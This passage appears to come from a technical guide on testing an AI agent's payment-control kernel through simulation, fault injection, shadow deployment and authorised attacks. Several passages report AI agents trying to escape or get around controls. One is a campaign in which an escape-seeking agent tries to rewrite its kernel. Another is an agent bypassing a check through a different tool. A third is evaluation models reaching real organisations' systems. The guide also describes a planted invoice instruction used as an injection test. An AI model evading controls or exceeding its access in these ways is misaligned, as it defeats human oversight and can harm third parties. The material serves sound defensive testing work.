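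He and Yu replaced almost everything with stand-ins except the gateway and the store that records used permissions. Their agent was a script that behaved as if the attack had already succeeded, so they make no claim about how often the attack would work on a real model. They tried three direct routes to the imitation target, and all failed. They don't treat this as evidence of complete mediation, because a real company would first have to list every program able to change the target.

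In another test, the researchers deliberately wrote rules that permitted a harmful action, and the gateway carried it out with a valid permission. The mechanism worked correctly, as it did with the flawed policies described earlier.

A stand-in can also hide a fault in the real parts. Xu ran trials in which the target carried out an action but its reply was lost or late, so that the runtime might try again. Three versions of the runtime had no protection against repeating an action. For each kind of fault, these versions repeated the action in all 16 trials that added an alert and all 17 that updated a support ticket, but in none of the 17 that moved a case from one state to another. In those 17 trials, the target prevented the repetition by rejecting the second request, because the case was no longer in the state the request required.

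The office firm's simulation could mislead it in the same way. If the imitation bank rejects a second payment with the same invoice number and the real bank does not, the system could pass every test of C5 even if its approval store is broken.

### Injecting faults to test C3

*EAST* (2026) defines fault injection, for robots in simulated environments, as deliberately disturbing chosen components or signals while a system runs. For agents, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places small programs called interceptors between the agent and the things it uses. An interceptor can delay a reply, corrupt it or reverse the result of a safety check without any change to the agent or the things it uses.

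To test C3, the office firm puts an interceptor between the gateway and the kernel. It sends an approved payment that would normally succeed, and the interceptor does one of the following to the kernel's reply:

- discards it
- holds it until the gateway has stopped waiting, then delivers it
- cuts it off halfway
- replaces it with an error message
- replaces it with a "permit" from an earlier request.

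The imitation bank should receive no payment in any of these cases, but should receive one when the interceptor leaves the reply alone. The late reply is especially important to test, because the gateway may still contain code that acts on a reply after the request has timed out.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* reports six tests of this kind on the client software that contacts the kernel. In these tests, the client never treated a server error, a timeout, an unreachable kernel or a forged signature as approval. The tests cover types of failure that the paper's machine-checked proof of the circuit breaker takes as inputs.

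Xu's experiment compared versions of the runtime by giving each one 100 actions with invalid or outdated authority. The fail-open version carried out all 100, and the three fail-closed versions carried out none. The fail-open result shows that the actions would have taken effect if nothing had stopped them, which rules out the possibility that the requests were malformed and would have failed anyway. The simplest fail-closed version was no slower than the fail-open one.

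For much the same reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including a control that should fail. The office firm could set its gateway to fail open and repeat the five faults. If the imitation bank still receives no payments, something is wrong with the test.

A system can fail closed too late. Xu's most elaborate runtime would not mark an action as complete until it had saved evidence of it, but it sent the action before saving the evidence. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, and refusing to mark them as complete could not undo anything the target had already done. The office firm therefore has to decide whether the gateway should check that the audit log is working before making a payment, and then test what happens when the log is full.

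### Placing a fault to test C6

A test of the stop switch depends on when someone turns it on.

| Moment | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Before the kernel considers the payment | The kernel refuses it |
| After the kernel permits it, but before the gateway sends it | The gateway checks the switch again and holds the payment |
| After the gateway sends it, but before the bank replies | The payment may go through, and the firm has to find out whether it did |
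| After the bank confirms it | The payment stands, and the kernel refuses the next one |

No stop switch can guarantee more than this at the third moment because, as He and Yu point out, withdrawing permission cannot recall a request that a remote system has already accepted. The firm should reword C6 to cover only payments the gateway has not yet sent.

Payments with an uncertain outcome also need a procedure. In 100 of Xu's trials, the runtime crashed after the target had acted. A version that suppressed repeated actions but did not query the target produced no duplicates and left the outcome unknown every time. The full version queried the target and determined the outcome in all 100 trials. At the office, someone should compare the bank's list of payments with the approvals before restarting the agent.

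The second moment is the hardest to test because it is short. Suppose a payment takes two seconds to process, and the gap between the kernel's answer and the sending of the payment lasts one millisecond. A tester who turned on the switch at a random time would hit the gap about once in 2,000 attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends pausing the program at a named point in the code instead of relying on a timer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects faults at random, into 20% of tool calls by default. Random faults are useful for measuring how an agent copes with unreliable services, but they are an inefficient way to reach one particular gap.

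The tester must also confirm that the fault occurred. In Xu's original experiment, 500 trials on each computer were meant to include a lost or delayed reply, but no record showed which fault had happened. Xu classed them all as unknown and ran more trials with better records. A test of the stop switch could look like a success even if the switch never came on, because the payment might fail for some other reason.

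The switch's own record can fail too. The firm should make that record unreadable and check that the kernel then refuses everything.

### The four-level attack campaign

Fault injection usually disturbs one thing at a time. ARYA Labs also tested its kernel against a program that kept trying to escape it. The program was a version of a world model, which is software that predicts how its surroundings will behave. It could propose and apply changes to its own components, but the kernel had to authorise each one.

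*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* describes four levels of testing, each closer to the complete system than the one before:

| What was running | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The decision function in a single process | 100 authorisation round-trips | No bypass |
| The decision function in a clean virtual machine | 102 round-trips | No bypass |
| The full application, with the compiled kernel answering over a network protocol | 6,038 round-trips | No bypass |
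| The full application, with an agent built to seek escape | 1,000 attempted self-modifications | 704 against protected parts refused, 296 harmless ones permitted |

The first three levels involved 6,240 authorisation round-trips, each consisting of one request and the kernel's answer. The researchers counted a bypass if the kernel authorised a change to a protected part without a genuine token from the operator, accepted a forged instruction to override a rule, or permitted anything while the stop switch was on. At the third level, the kernel rejected 3,015 forgeries. It accepted a genuine override from the operator, as it should, and refused the same override once the stop switch was on.

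At the fourth level, the agent repeatedly tried to rewrite the rules, the kernel and other parts that controlled it, while also proposing harmless improvements elsewhere. The kernel refused all 704 attempts on protected parts. With the stop switch on, it refused another 300 changes, 91 of which were harmless. The paper describes the switch as already on when these 300 began, so they test the first moment in the table for C6, not the more difficult second one.

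The campaign ran on a replica of the production system, although the paper's abstract calls it an evaluation on a "live" system. ARYA Labs used a replica because it thought releasing an escape-seeking agent near confidential data would be imprudent. By the office firm's grades, the kernel is simulation-tested against these attacks. The paper describes the replica as exact, but ARYA Labs ran the campaign itself and had not yet commissioned outside attackers to test a deployed kernel.

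The simulation used a limited number of attack types. The first level, for example, used eight, including forged instructions, replayed tokens and attempts to disguise which part a change would affect. The researchers say that the result is evidence only about the types they tested. They also assumed that the agent could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that supplies the rules, so the simulation did not test attackers who could do either.

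The results are also counts of verdicts, and the researchers did not confirm that the changes the kernel permitted were made and remained in place. The 296 "permit" verdicts therefore do not establish that 296 improvements worked. To test effects as well as verdicts, the researchers could have compared the system's files before and after each attempt, including the protected files that should have stayed the same.

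### What a run without failures implies

A reader might want to turn 704 refusals out of 704 into a failure rate. The simplest model assumes that every trial fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use it for software that receives a series of inputs. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ trials is $1 - (1-p)^n$, so the chance of none is

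$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. To find an upper bound at 95% confidence, we look for the value of $p$ at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A simpler version follows from taking logarithms. The equation becomes $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and the right-hand side is almost exactly $-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

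$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 704 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 0.42% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of 704 trials would finish without a failure. A bound of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure.

However, the formula does not strictly apply to the 704 attempts, because it assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the claim is about. The developer designed an agent to attack particular parts of the system, and nobody knows what share of all possible attacks its attempts represent. Real attackers do not choose requests at random either. If one request in a billion gets past the kernel, an attacker who discovers it can send it every time.

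Another problem is that repeating a trial adds no evidence when the code is deterministic and the input and state are the same. Xu's 100 trials with invalid authority used only 13 distinct proposals from six constructed cases. The bound is 3% if all 100 trials are treated as independent, 21% if only the 13 proposals are, and 39% if only the six cases are. Xu warns against reading the hundreds of trials in the study as independent cases.

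Repeating a test is more useful when timing can vary, because the same requests may then arrive in a different order. He and Yu created 82 single-use permissions and had either 32 or 128 clients try to claim each one at once. Exactly one client succeeded in each race. A failure would be two clients claiming the same permission, so it makes more sense to count the 82 races as trials than the 6,560 individual attempts. The races also all ran on one computer and may have resembled one another.

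*ZeroGate* (2026) reports ten fault scenarios for a gate that controls agents. In one, eight processes competed for three units of a quota, and the gate admitted three and denied five. The paper treats each scenario as one recorded history, not as an estimate of how often the gate fails, and most fault-injection results should be read the same way.

Correlation can matter even when the inputs differ. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the effect ranges from negligible to too great to ignore, depending on the details of the assessment.

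The office firm could meet the formula's assumptions more closely by drawing a new request at random for each trial from a written description of its normal invoices. The bound would then apply to requests that fit that description. For attacks chosen by hand, the formula is most useful for rejecting exaggerated claims. Even if every assumption held, 704 trials could not support a claim that the failure rate is as low as one in a million.

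### Very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this limit long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

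Finding and repairing faults during the test does not avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Repairs also change the program under test. If the office firm repairs a fault after 700 successful trials, those trials tested the kernel as it was before the repair, and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

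Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the question through probabilities of future failure. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time $t_0$ without a failure. On their model, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

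An observer with other reasons for confidence can start with a stronger belief, but most of the conclusion then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. That person essentially has to believe this before the test begins. A proof could be one reason to believe it. In 1993, they thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. A kernel that reads a few fields and gives one of two answers is a better candidate for this assurance than most software, although its proofs still depend on the assumptions described earlier.

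Adding a second layer is an alternative that helps, but only a test of the two layers together can show by how much. If the kernel and a second checker each miss one bad payment in a thousand, multiplying the rates to conclude that both miss only one in a million is valid only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. For example, an invoice with an unusual currency format might confuse both checkers.

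Engineers have not abandoned statistical testing despite these results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends it, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The office kernel also has an advantage over an aircraft, because it makes few decisions and each one is quick. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for slow systems that people can test much faster than they run in use. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a system to the aircraft standard would take about 32 years if it receives one input an hour, but only 16 days if it receives one a month.

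Suppose the office agent proposes 20 payments a day and each simulated decision takes ten milliseconds. Simulating three million decisions would take a little over eight hours, while reaching that many real ones would take the firm about 411 years. At 20 payments a day, a kernel that made one random error per million decisions would make one about every 137 years, so there is little reason to demand a lower rate.

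The firm would also need a way to determine whether each of the three million answers was right, which Butler and Finelli warn can take longer than running the program. It could check the answers against its proved model, as Cedar's developers do. The simulated invoices would also have to resemble real ones closely enough for the result to hold in deployment. Even then, the result would not cover an attacker, who can deliberately search for the one request in a million that the system gets wrong.

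### What simulation does better than live testing

Besides being fast, simulation lets testers run destructive tests that no responsible firm would run on a live system, such as the one it uses to pay suppliers. They can delete the approval store, fill the audit log or let a hostile agent try to replace the kernel, and then restore everything from a copy.

Simulation can also produce faults that rarely happen on their own. Suppose the office system takes half a second to record a payment after the bank has accepted it. With 20 payments a day, these gaps add up to ten seconds a day. If the system crashes once a month at a random time, it will crash during one of those gaps about once in 720 years. An interceptor can cause a crash there in every trial. Xu did this 100 times for each version of the runtime and found that suppressing duplicates did not establish whether an action had taken place.

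Developers need to reproduce a failure to find its cause and check the repair. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) saves the random seed, the schedule of faults and the stand-ins' replies for this purpose. A language model makes exact repetition harder because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. To avoid this, Xu recorded 96 model responses before the experiment and replayed them to every version of the runtime, so the model could not cause any difference between versions.

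## Testing the system live

The firm eventually has to connect the office system to its real bank, but it can do this in stages, starting with one that puts no money at risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to AI systems that learn by trial and error, gives a typical order. A new controller first has to pass offline and simulated tests. It then runs in shadow mode, logging what it would have done while the existing controller still acts. Next it takes over a limited share of the work, a step engineers call a canary. It takes over the rest only after people have tested the monitoring and the procedure for switching back to the old controller.

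An access-control system also has to withstand people who want to defeat it, so the office firm adds a stage in which testers attack the system with permission:

| Stage | Condition for starting | Signal to stop | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow testing: the kernel records verdicts and a clerk pays by hand | The same build has passed the simulation tests | The system delays the clerk's work, or its log loses proposals | C1 and C2, for verdicts on real proposals |
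| Enforcement for a small share: the system handles payments under €200 to known suppliers | Someone has explained every disagreement between the clerk and the kernel, and has practised switching back to the clerk | A payment without a matching permit, or two payments on one approval | C1, C2 and C5, for small payments through the real bank, and C6 if staff practise using the stop switch |
| Full enforcement with monitoring | The small share has run through a month-end without a stop signal, and test alerts reach the person on duty | Either signal above, a sudden change in the share of refusals, or an unexpected change of build or settings | C1, C2 and C5, for the firm's ordinary traffic, and C4 as far as outside records agree with the log |
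| Authorised attack tests | The owner and the bank have agreed in writing what testers may do, and the account holds only what the firm can afford to lose | An effect outside the agreed limits, or signs of a real intruder | C3, C4, C5 and C6, against the attacks tried |

C7 is missing because nobody has built the two-person approval service.

### From recorded verdicts to enforced ones

The useful results in the first stage are the cases where the clerk and the kernel disagree. The clerk may pay an invoice that the kernel would have refused, or reject one that it would have permitted. According to *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a similar control for company agents, mismatches in shadow mode reveal ambiguous rules and types of action that the rules omit. For example, the office agent might receive a credit note and propose a payment of minus €300, a case nobody considered when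 writing the rules.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which controls which AI models its staff and software may call and how much they may spend. A separate system controls tools. The gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles millions of requests a day. PayPal first runs new controls in shadow mode, on real traffic with blocking turned off, and turns blocking on once people understand the effect. One reason is that a new budget also counts money already spent in the current period, so a monthly cap introduced on the 20th could block some people immediately.

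Rules about totals also cause trouble while a clerk is still making payments. Suppose the firm has paid €9,000 of its €10,000 limit today, and the clerk makes a further €2,000 payment that the kernel would refuse. If the kernel counts only the payments it would have permitted, its total stays at €9,000, and it will permit another €500 even though the firm is already over the limit. The firm therefore has to enter the clerk's actual payments in the kernel's records, including in the second stage, when the clerk still handles the larger invoices.

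*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on robots, uses a threshold to decide when shadow testing can end. A new capability may take effect only if its shadow decisions diverge from the existing ones by less than a set amount and it passes several compatibility checks. A single threshold would suit payments badly, because one permit for a fraudster's account matters more than twenty refusals over a misspelt name. The firm could require every wrong permit to be explained before testing ends and set a looser limit for wrong refusals.

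The shadow test should also count errors separately. When PayPal's gateway cannot evaluate a spending rule, it only logs the error in shadow mode but refuses the request under enforcement. A kernel that crashed on one invoice in fifty would delay no payments during shadow testing, but would delay one in fifty as soon as enforcement began. Shadow testing also cannot support C3, because the gateway has nothing to block.

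In the second stage, a wrong permit can cost money for the first time. *VeriWeave Govern* recommends enforcing only low-risk permits and clear refusals at first, while people review anything more consequential. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a canary needs an explicit stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop it. At the office, the clerk who notices a double payment at 6 p.m. must be allowed to turn the agent off without finding the owner.

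The same paper says that a system must not change itself during the canary, because people would then be monitoring a different system from the one that passed the earlier tests. If the office firm edits a rule halfway through the second stage, the payments made before the edit are evidence about the old rules.

### How AWS replaced its authorization engine

AWS has carried out a far larger shadow test. Its authorization engine decides whether to allow each request to more than 200 cloud services, and it runs over a billion times a second. By 2019, its developers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not alter decisions for an existing customer. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year effort to build a replacement meant to make exactly the same decisions.

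They first read the old engine's Java code and documentation to work out what it did, then wrote a specification in Dafny, the language Moon and Varshney used for PocketFlow. To check that the specification meant what they intended, they proved 52 lemmas, or small theorems, about it. One is that a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it, which is the office firm's C2. Another is that two asterisks in a row in a text pattern match the same text as one.

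They also ran an early version of the specification against the old engine on generated inputs and found 13 differences. The old engine would have refused almost any random request immediately, so they wrote generators that usually produced matching rules and requests.

The specification was too slow for production. Its text-pattern matching, for instance, could take exponential time. The team wrote a faster program in Dafny and proved that it gives the same result as the specification for every input. They then used their own compiler to translate this program into Java that the old engine's maintainers could read and review. Nobody proved the compiler correct, and the proofs assumed how Java's standard libraries behave, so both were in the trusted base.

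The team ran shadow tests throughout 2023. The old engine kept making the decisions while the new one received the same requests, and the system reported any differences. The team started with 0.1% of samples and raised the share to 100% as mismatches became rarer. They deployed eight successive versions this way and found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools.

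One mismatch arose because the old engine used milliseconds, but the developers had deliberately left them out of the specification. They reasoned that a rule change takes seconds to spread through a worldwide system anyway. If a rule permitted access until 0.5 seconds past noon and a request arrived at 0.7 seconds past noon, the old engine would refuse it, but an engine that ignored milliseconds would treat both times as noon and permit it. The proof that the program matched its specification could not expose this error, because the error was in the specification. Other mismatches involved unusual wildcard patterns and the representation of Unicode text.

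The eighth version agreed with the old engine on $10^{15}$ production samples. AWS put it into service in early 2024 and ran the old engine as the shadow for another month. AWS found no differences and turned the old engine off. The new engine was about three times as fast.

Like ARYA Labs' comparison of its Python and Rust kernels, this is strong evidence of compatibility but weaker evidence of correctness. If both engines wrongly allowed some kind of request, the shadow test would count every such answer as an agreement. The lemmas give some protection because they state the documented behavior and the developers' expectations, but they protect only against errors that contradict a lemma.

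The office firm has no old engine, so it compares the kernel with a clerk, and these two can also share an error. If the rules omit a check on recently changed bank accounts and the clerk doesn't make it either, both will approve a fraudulent invoice. The firm also has far fewer cases to compare. AWS's engine makes $10^{15}$ decisions in about twelve days at a billion a second, while the firm collects 1,800 payments in three months at 20 a day. By the zero-failure bound, even perfect agreement on those payments would only rule out a disagreement rate above about 0.17% on similar invoices.

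### Looking for ways around the kernel

The AWS test compared two decisions on the same access request. It did not test whether every service checks access before it acts, which is the subject of C4.

The office firm can test C4 directly by trying to break it. A tester logs in to the agent's machine with the agent's own account, and tries to:

- connect to the bank's payment service, the mail server and the file server
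- reach an outside computer that the firm controls, by name, by numeric address and by hiding data in a name lookup
- read the gateway's passwords
- send a payment instruction straight to the part of the gateway that contacts the bank
- write an approval into the approval store.

Every attempted connection should fail. The tester then repeats the connections from the gateway's machine, where the permitted ones should succeed. Without this second test, a failed connection to the bank could mean that the bank's service was down. The list of destinations should come from the running system, including its open connections and stored passwords. When *Governed MCP* counted paths in this way, the result contradicted the earlier claim that all of them were mediated.

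A tester can miss a route, so the firm can also stop the kernel for an hour during the working day. If a payment or an email from the agent still goes out, either the gateway has failed open or the agent has another route. This test can find routes that nobody listed, but only if something uses them during that hour.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* describes permanent checks of this kind. ARYA Labs placed four checkpoints between the agent and the actions it can take, and the build process rejects an installation that lacks any of them. The agent will not start if it cannot reach the kernel. A background program looks for allowed actions that did not pass through the expected checkpoints. The paper gives no figures for what this program has found in production.

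To find payments that bypassed the kernel, the firm should also reconcile the kernel's log with the bank's list. Suppose the gateway attaches a unique reference to each payment. Let $B$ be the set of payments the bank lists for a month and $L$ the set of payments the kernel's log shows as permitted. Two differences matter:

$$B \setminus L \quad \text{(paid without a permit)} \qquad\qquad L \setminus B \quad \text{(permitted but not paid)}$$

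If the bank lists 431 payments and 420 match a permit, the firm has to account for the other eleven. The owner may remember making ten of them by hand, which leaves one to investigate. If the agent had its own bank account, the ten manual payments would not appear in the list and the eleventh would be obvious. A permit without a payment is usually a failed transfer. Two payments with the same reference would violate C5. Comparing the sets alone would not reveal the duplicate, so the firm also has to count the entries.

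The same method works for email if the mail provider keeps its own list of sent messages. It works less well for files, because reading a file changes nothing outside the firm, and the only trace may be in the file server's log. Reconciliation also finds violations only after they happen.

Reconciliation is no more reliable than the logs. PayPal's gateway originally placed its usage records in an in-memory queue. Sasidharan and colleagues report that this queue silently lost records when it was full, when the software shut down and when a user disconnected early. If the office kernel's log lost a permit this way, reconciliation would report a bypass that never occurred, and after a few such reports people might stop investigating them. PayPal moved the logging to the proxy, the program through which all the gateway's traffic passes, and ran both logging systems in parallel to compare them.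 The proxy still silently discarded some fields until engineers changed a setting, and only a test with the real proxy exposed the fault.

### What live traffic leaves out

Ordinary traffic may never test the most important rules. In normal use, ARYA Labs' self-modifying program makes about ten changes to itself and then stops, so watching it would show only how the kernel handled about ten harmless requests. The attacking version made 1,000 attempts on the replica. The office firm should count how often each rule decided a case. If none of its 1,800 payments went to an account that had changed within the past week, the rule about changed accounts has not been tested live.

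Authorised attacks can fill some of these gaps. Testers might send the firm's ordinary mailbox an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account that the firm also owns. They might request ten payments of €1 on a single approval, or stop the kernel just as an approved €1 payment arrives. Unlike a replica, the live system has its real passwords, network settings and leftover software. Even if the system blocks every attack, it may still be vulnerable to attacks that were not tried, as Anderson's panel recognised.

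Shadow mode also can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. Once enforcement starts, it might give up, ask a manager, repeat the request many times or look for another way to do the job. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* recounts a case from a competitor's launch material in which an agent in production got past a check by taking the same action through a different tool. A firm that had only run that check in shadow mode would have had no warning. Testers can first observe these reactions in the second stage, and they should read what the agent did after each refusal.

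Some failures, such as the loss of the real approval store, are too harmful to provoke in a live system, so the firm has to rely on proofs and simulation. For others, testers can use a harmless substitute. To find out whether the agent can leak a client's file, for example, they can plant a fake confidential file containing a phrase that appears nowhere else, then search outgoing mail for that phrase. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that, for an agent that can change records, shadow mode or human approval of each action may be more suitable than live execution.

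Live evidence also goes out of date, and what becomes outdated depends on the change:

- After a change of language model, the proofs about the kernel still hold, but the agent may propose different actions and react differently to refusals.
- After a change to the rules, earlier verdicts no longer show how the system will treat the affected payments.
- After a change to the kernel's code, someone has to repeat the proofs and shadow test the new build.
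- After the firm adds a tool or alters its network, the search for other routes has to start again.

Renewing the evidence can take time. At AWS, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days until the team made the proofs more stable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording which version was running, its settings, who authorized it, and whether it was in a pilot, a partial rollout or full use. With those records, the firm could tell whether a payment from March is evidence about the system it runs in October.

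### Replicas and credit for tests on the target

ARYA Labs' attacks on its replica were much harsher than anything in ordinary traffic, but a replica includes only what its builders knew to copy. If somebody left an old bank password on the office agent's machine two years ago, a replica built from the installation instructions would not contain it, and no attack on the replica could find it. A replica test is therefore weaker evidence about the installed system than any of the four live stages, even if it is the best evidence available about how the kernel responds to a determined attacker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise puts replay on a digital twin, a software copy of the real system, before shadow mode.

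Engineers of aircraft, trains and cars have to decide how much weight to give tests that don't run on the target, meaning the actual equipment. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, review the standards and find those for aviation the most specific. DO-178C governs aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. A proof can count towards showing that software and hardware are compatible if the mathematical model includes the hardware, but under DO-333, tests "in target hardware are always required".

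Developers have a harder time getting credit for simulation on ordinary computers. Eder and colleagues expect that it could count if the software ran on a detailed model of the real hardware, but regulators would need to revise the standards, and developers would have to show that the model was faithful. They also propose dividing tests between the real system and a separate test setup, though this comes from a position paper and is not an accepted rule. For a train controller, about 600 automated tests would check one software module in every relevant situation, away from the train. Tests on the real train would then cover every normal step the module can take, such as accelerating, braking and waiting for permission to move. Many unusual faults would not be tested on the train, because causing them there means tampering with its sensors.

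The office firm could divide its tests in a similar way. It would test most of the 72 combinations of approval, total, switch and kernel only in simulation, and check each normal outcome at least once on the live system: a payment that goes through, one that the kernel refuses, and one that waits while the stop switch is on.

Past use can also count as evidence, though not automatically. The section list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for US aviation officials, shows that DO-178C treats a product's service history as an alternative method of gaining approval. The list has separate headings for whether the history is relevant, whether there is enough of it, and how people collected and analysed problems. A year of payments without a reported error would be poor evidence if nobody had been looking for errors.

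Regulators have not always been clear about what simulation can show in place of tests on the target computer. In a comment to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, QinetiQ pointed out an apparent contradiction in a memorandum. According to one passage, simulation could not establish compatibility with the target computer. The next passage allowed an applicant to identify every difference between the simulated and target environments and explain why each was acceptable. Whether or not the regulator accepts such a list as evidence, readers can use it to see where a simulated result might not hold on the target.

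## Why results from simulation may not hold in deployment

The office firm can make the kind of list that QinetiQ's comment described, setting out each difference between the simulation and the installed system. The differences fall under five headings: the environment, the workload, the attacker, the agent's own behaviour and the version of the software. They damage different claims because a failure rate depends on two things. Let $p(x)$ be the share of requests that arise in situation $x$, and $f(x)$ the chance that the system does the wrong thing in that situation. The overall failure rate is

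$$F = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

A new workload or attacker changes $p$, and a different environment or version can change $f$. Replacing the agent mostly changes $p$, because the kernel receives different proposals but handles each one as before. A proof of C1 or C2 shows that $f(x) = 0$ in every situation its formal model covers, so $F$ is zero for any mix of those situations, and the proof still holds when the language model changes.

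A measured rate can change when the mix of attacks changes. Suppose testers send the office system 100 attacks. Ninety request a payment without an approval, and the kernel refuses them all. Ten imitate a known supplier's invoice with a new account number, and the managers notice six. The system has stopped 96% of the attacks. If a fraudster used only false supplier invoices, the same system would stop 60%. C1 would still hold, because every fraudulent payment would have an approval.

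### A route the simulator lacked

Suppose the firm runs its simulation on a computer with no outside network. On the real machine, a technician has installed a program that downloads software updates, and any process can use it to reach any website. The agent can therefore reach the internet by a route that no simulated test could have found.

This undermines C4, and without C4 the proofs of C1 and C2 cover only part of what the agent can do. A tester can look for such a route by repeating the live connection tests on the simulation machine and investigating any attempt that succeeds in only one of the two environments.

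A test environment can also be more open than its users believe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers evaluations whose prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied it. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic found them in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 runs.

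The sentence in the prompt described the network but did not close it. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path before the evaluations and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Only six runs were involved in the incidents, so someone who read 1,000 of the reviewed runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of them, whereas a connection attempt from an affected machine could have revealed the open route before any model used it.

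The three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One continued, one reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, and one eventually stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The office firm should test the barrier before putting a hostile agent behind it, and should not rely on the agent to notice if the barrier is missing.

### Simulated tools that give the right reply

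Even a properly sealed simulation can mislead if its tools work differently from the real ones. Some developers now use a language model to imitate a tool instead of programming a simulated version. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in this role on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the current records, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the records. The researchers compared both predictions with the result of running the code.

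When the records should have stayed the same, every model predicted this at least 97.5% of the time. When one or two items should have changed, the models got the records right in 22% to 50% of cases. With three to six changes, they got them right in 8.5% to 17.5% of cases.

Many of the wrong predictions came with a correct reply. For four of the models, the reply was correct in 50% to 64% of the failures on calls that should have made at least three changes. An imitation bank with this fault might answer "payment accepted" without adding the payment to its list. If the office system then paid twice on one approval and the bank listed only one of the payments, a test of C5 would still pass.

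The scoring is strict, because one wrong field counts as a failure and some fields, such as the time on a clock, cannot be inferred from the records. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off. The office firm can avoid the problem by writing its imitation bank as an ordinary program with a database.

It would still have to compare that program with the real bank. *MCP-Persona* (2026) made such a comparison for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace software service, using records of 25 successful and 25 failed uses. The researchers reconstructed the state of the service before each use and loaded it into the simulator. Both then started from the same data, so any difference in the result had to come from the tool's logic. A simulator built only from the documentation gave generic error messages where the real service gave specific codes. An office gateway tested on generic errors might misread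 the bank's code for "already accepted" and send the payment again, which would violate C5.

### Requests from real people

A program that generates test requests might always include the supplier, invoice number and amount. A real employee might write "pay the usual ones" and change her mind halfway through. The agent would have to guess, and might propose a payment based on last month's invoice.

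Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 customer service tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The simulated customers were more cooperative, supplied complete information early and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The people were also playing assigned roles, so customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulated ones.

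The office firm cannot correct simulation results by subtracting a fixed percentage. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

If the workload changes, the proofs of C1 and C2 still hold, but the firm's estimate of how many legitimate jobs will succeed becomes less reliable. So does any evidence for C1 or C2 that comes from a sample of test inputs. Simulated evidence for C3 and C5 can also become weaker, because a rush of requests at the end of the month may cause delays and overlapping payments that the simulation never produced.

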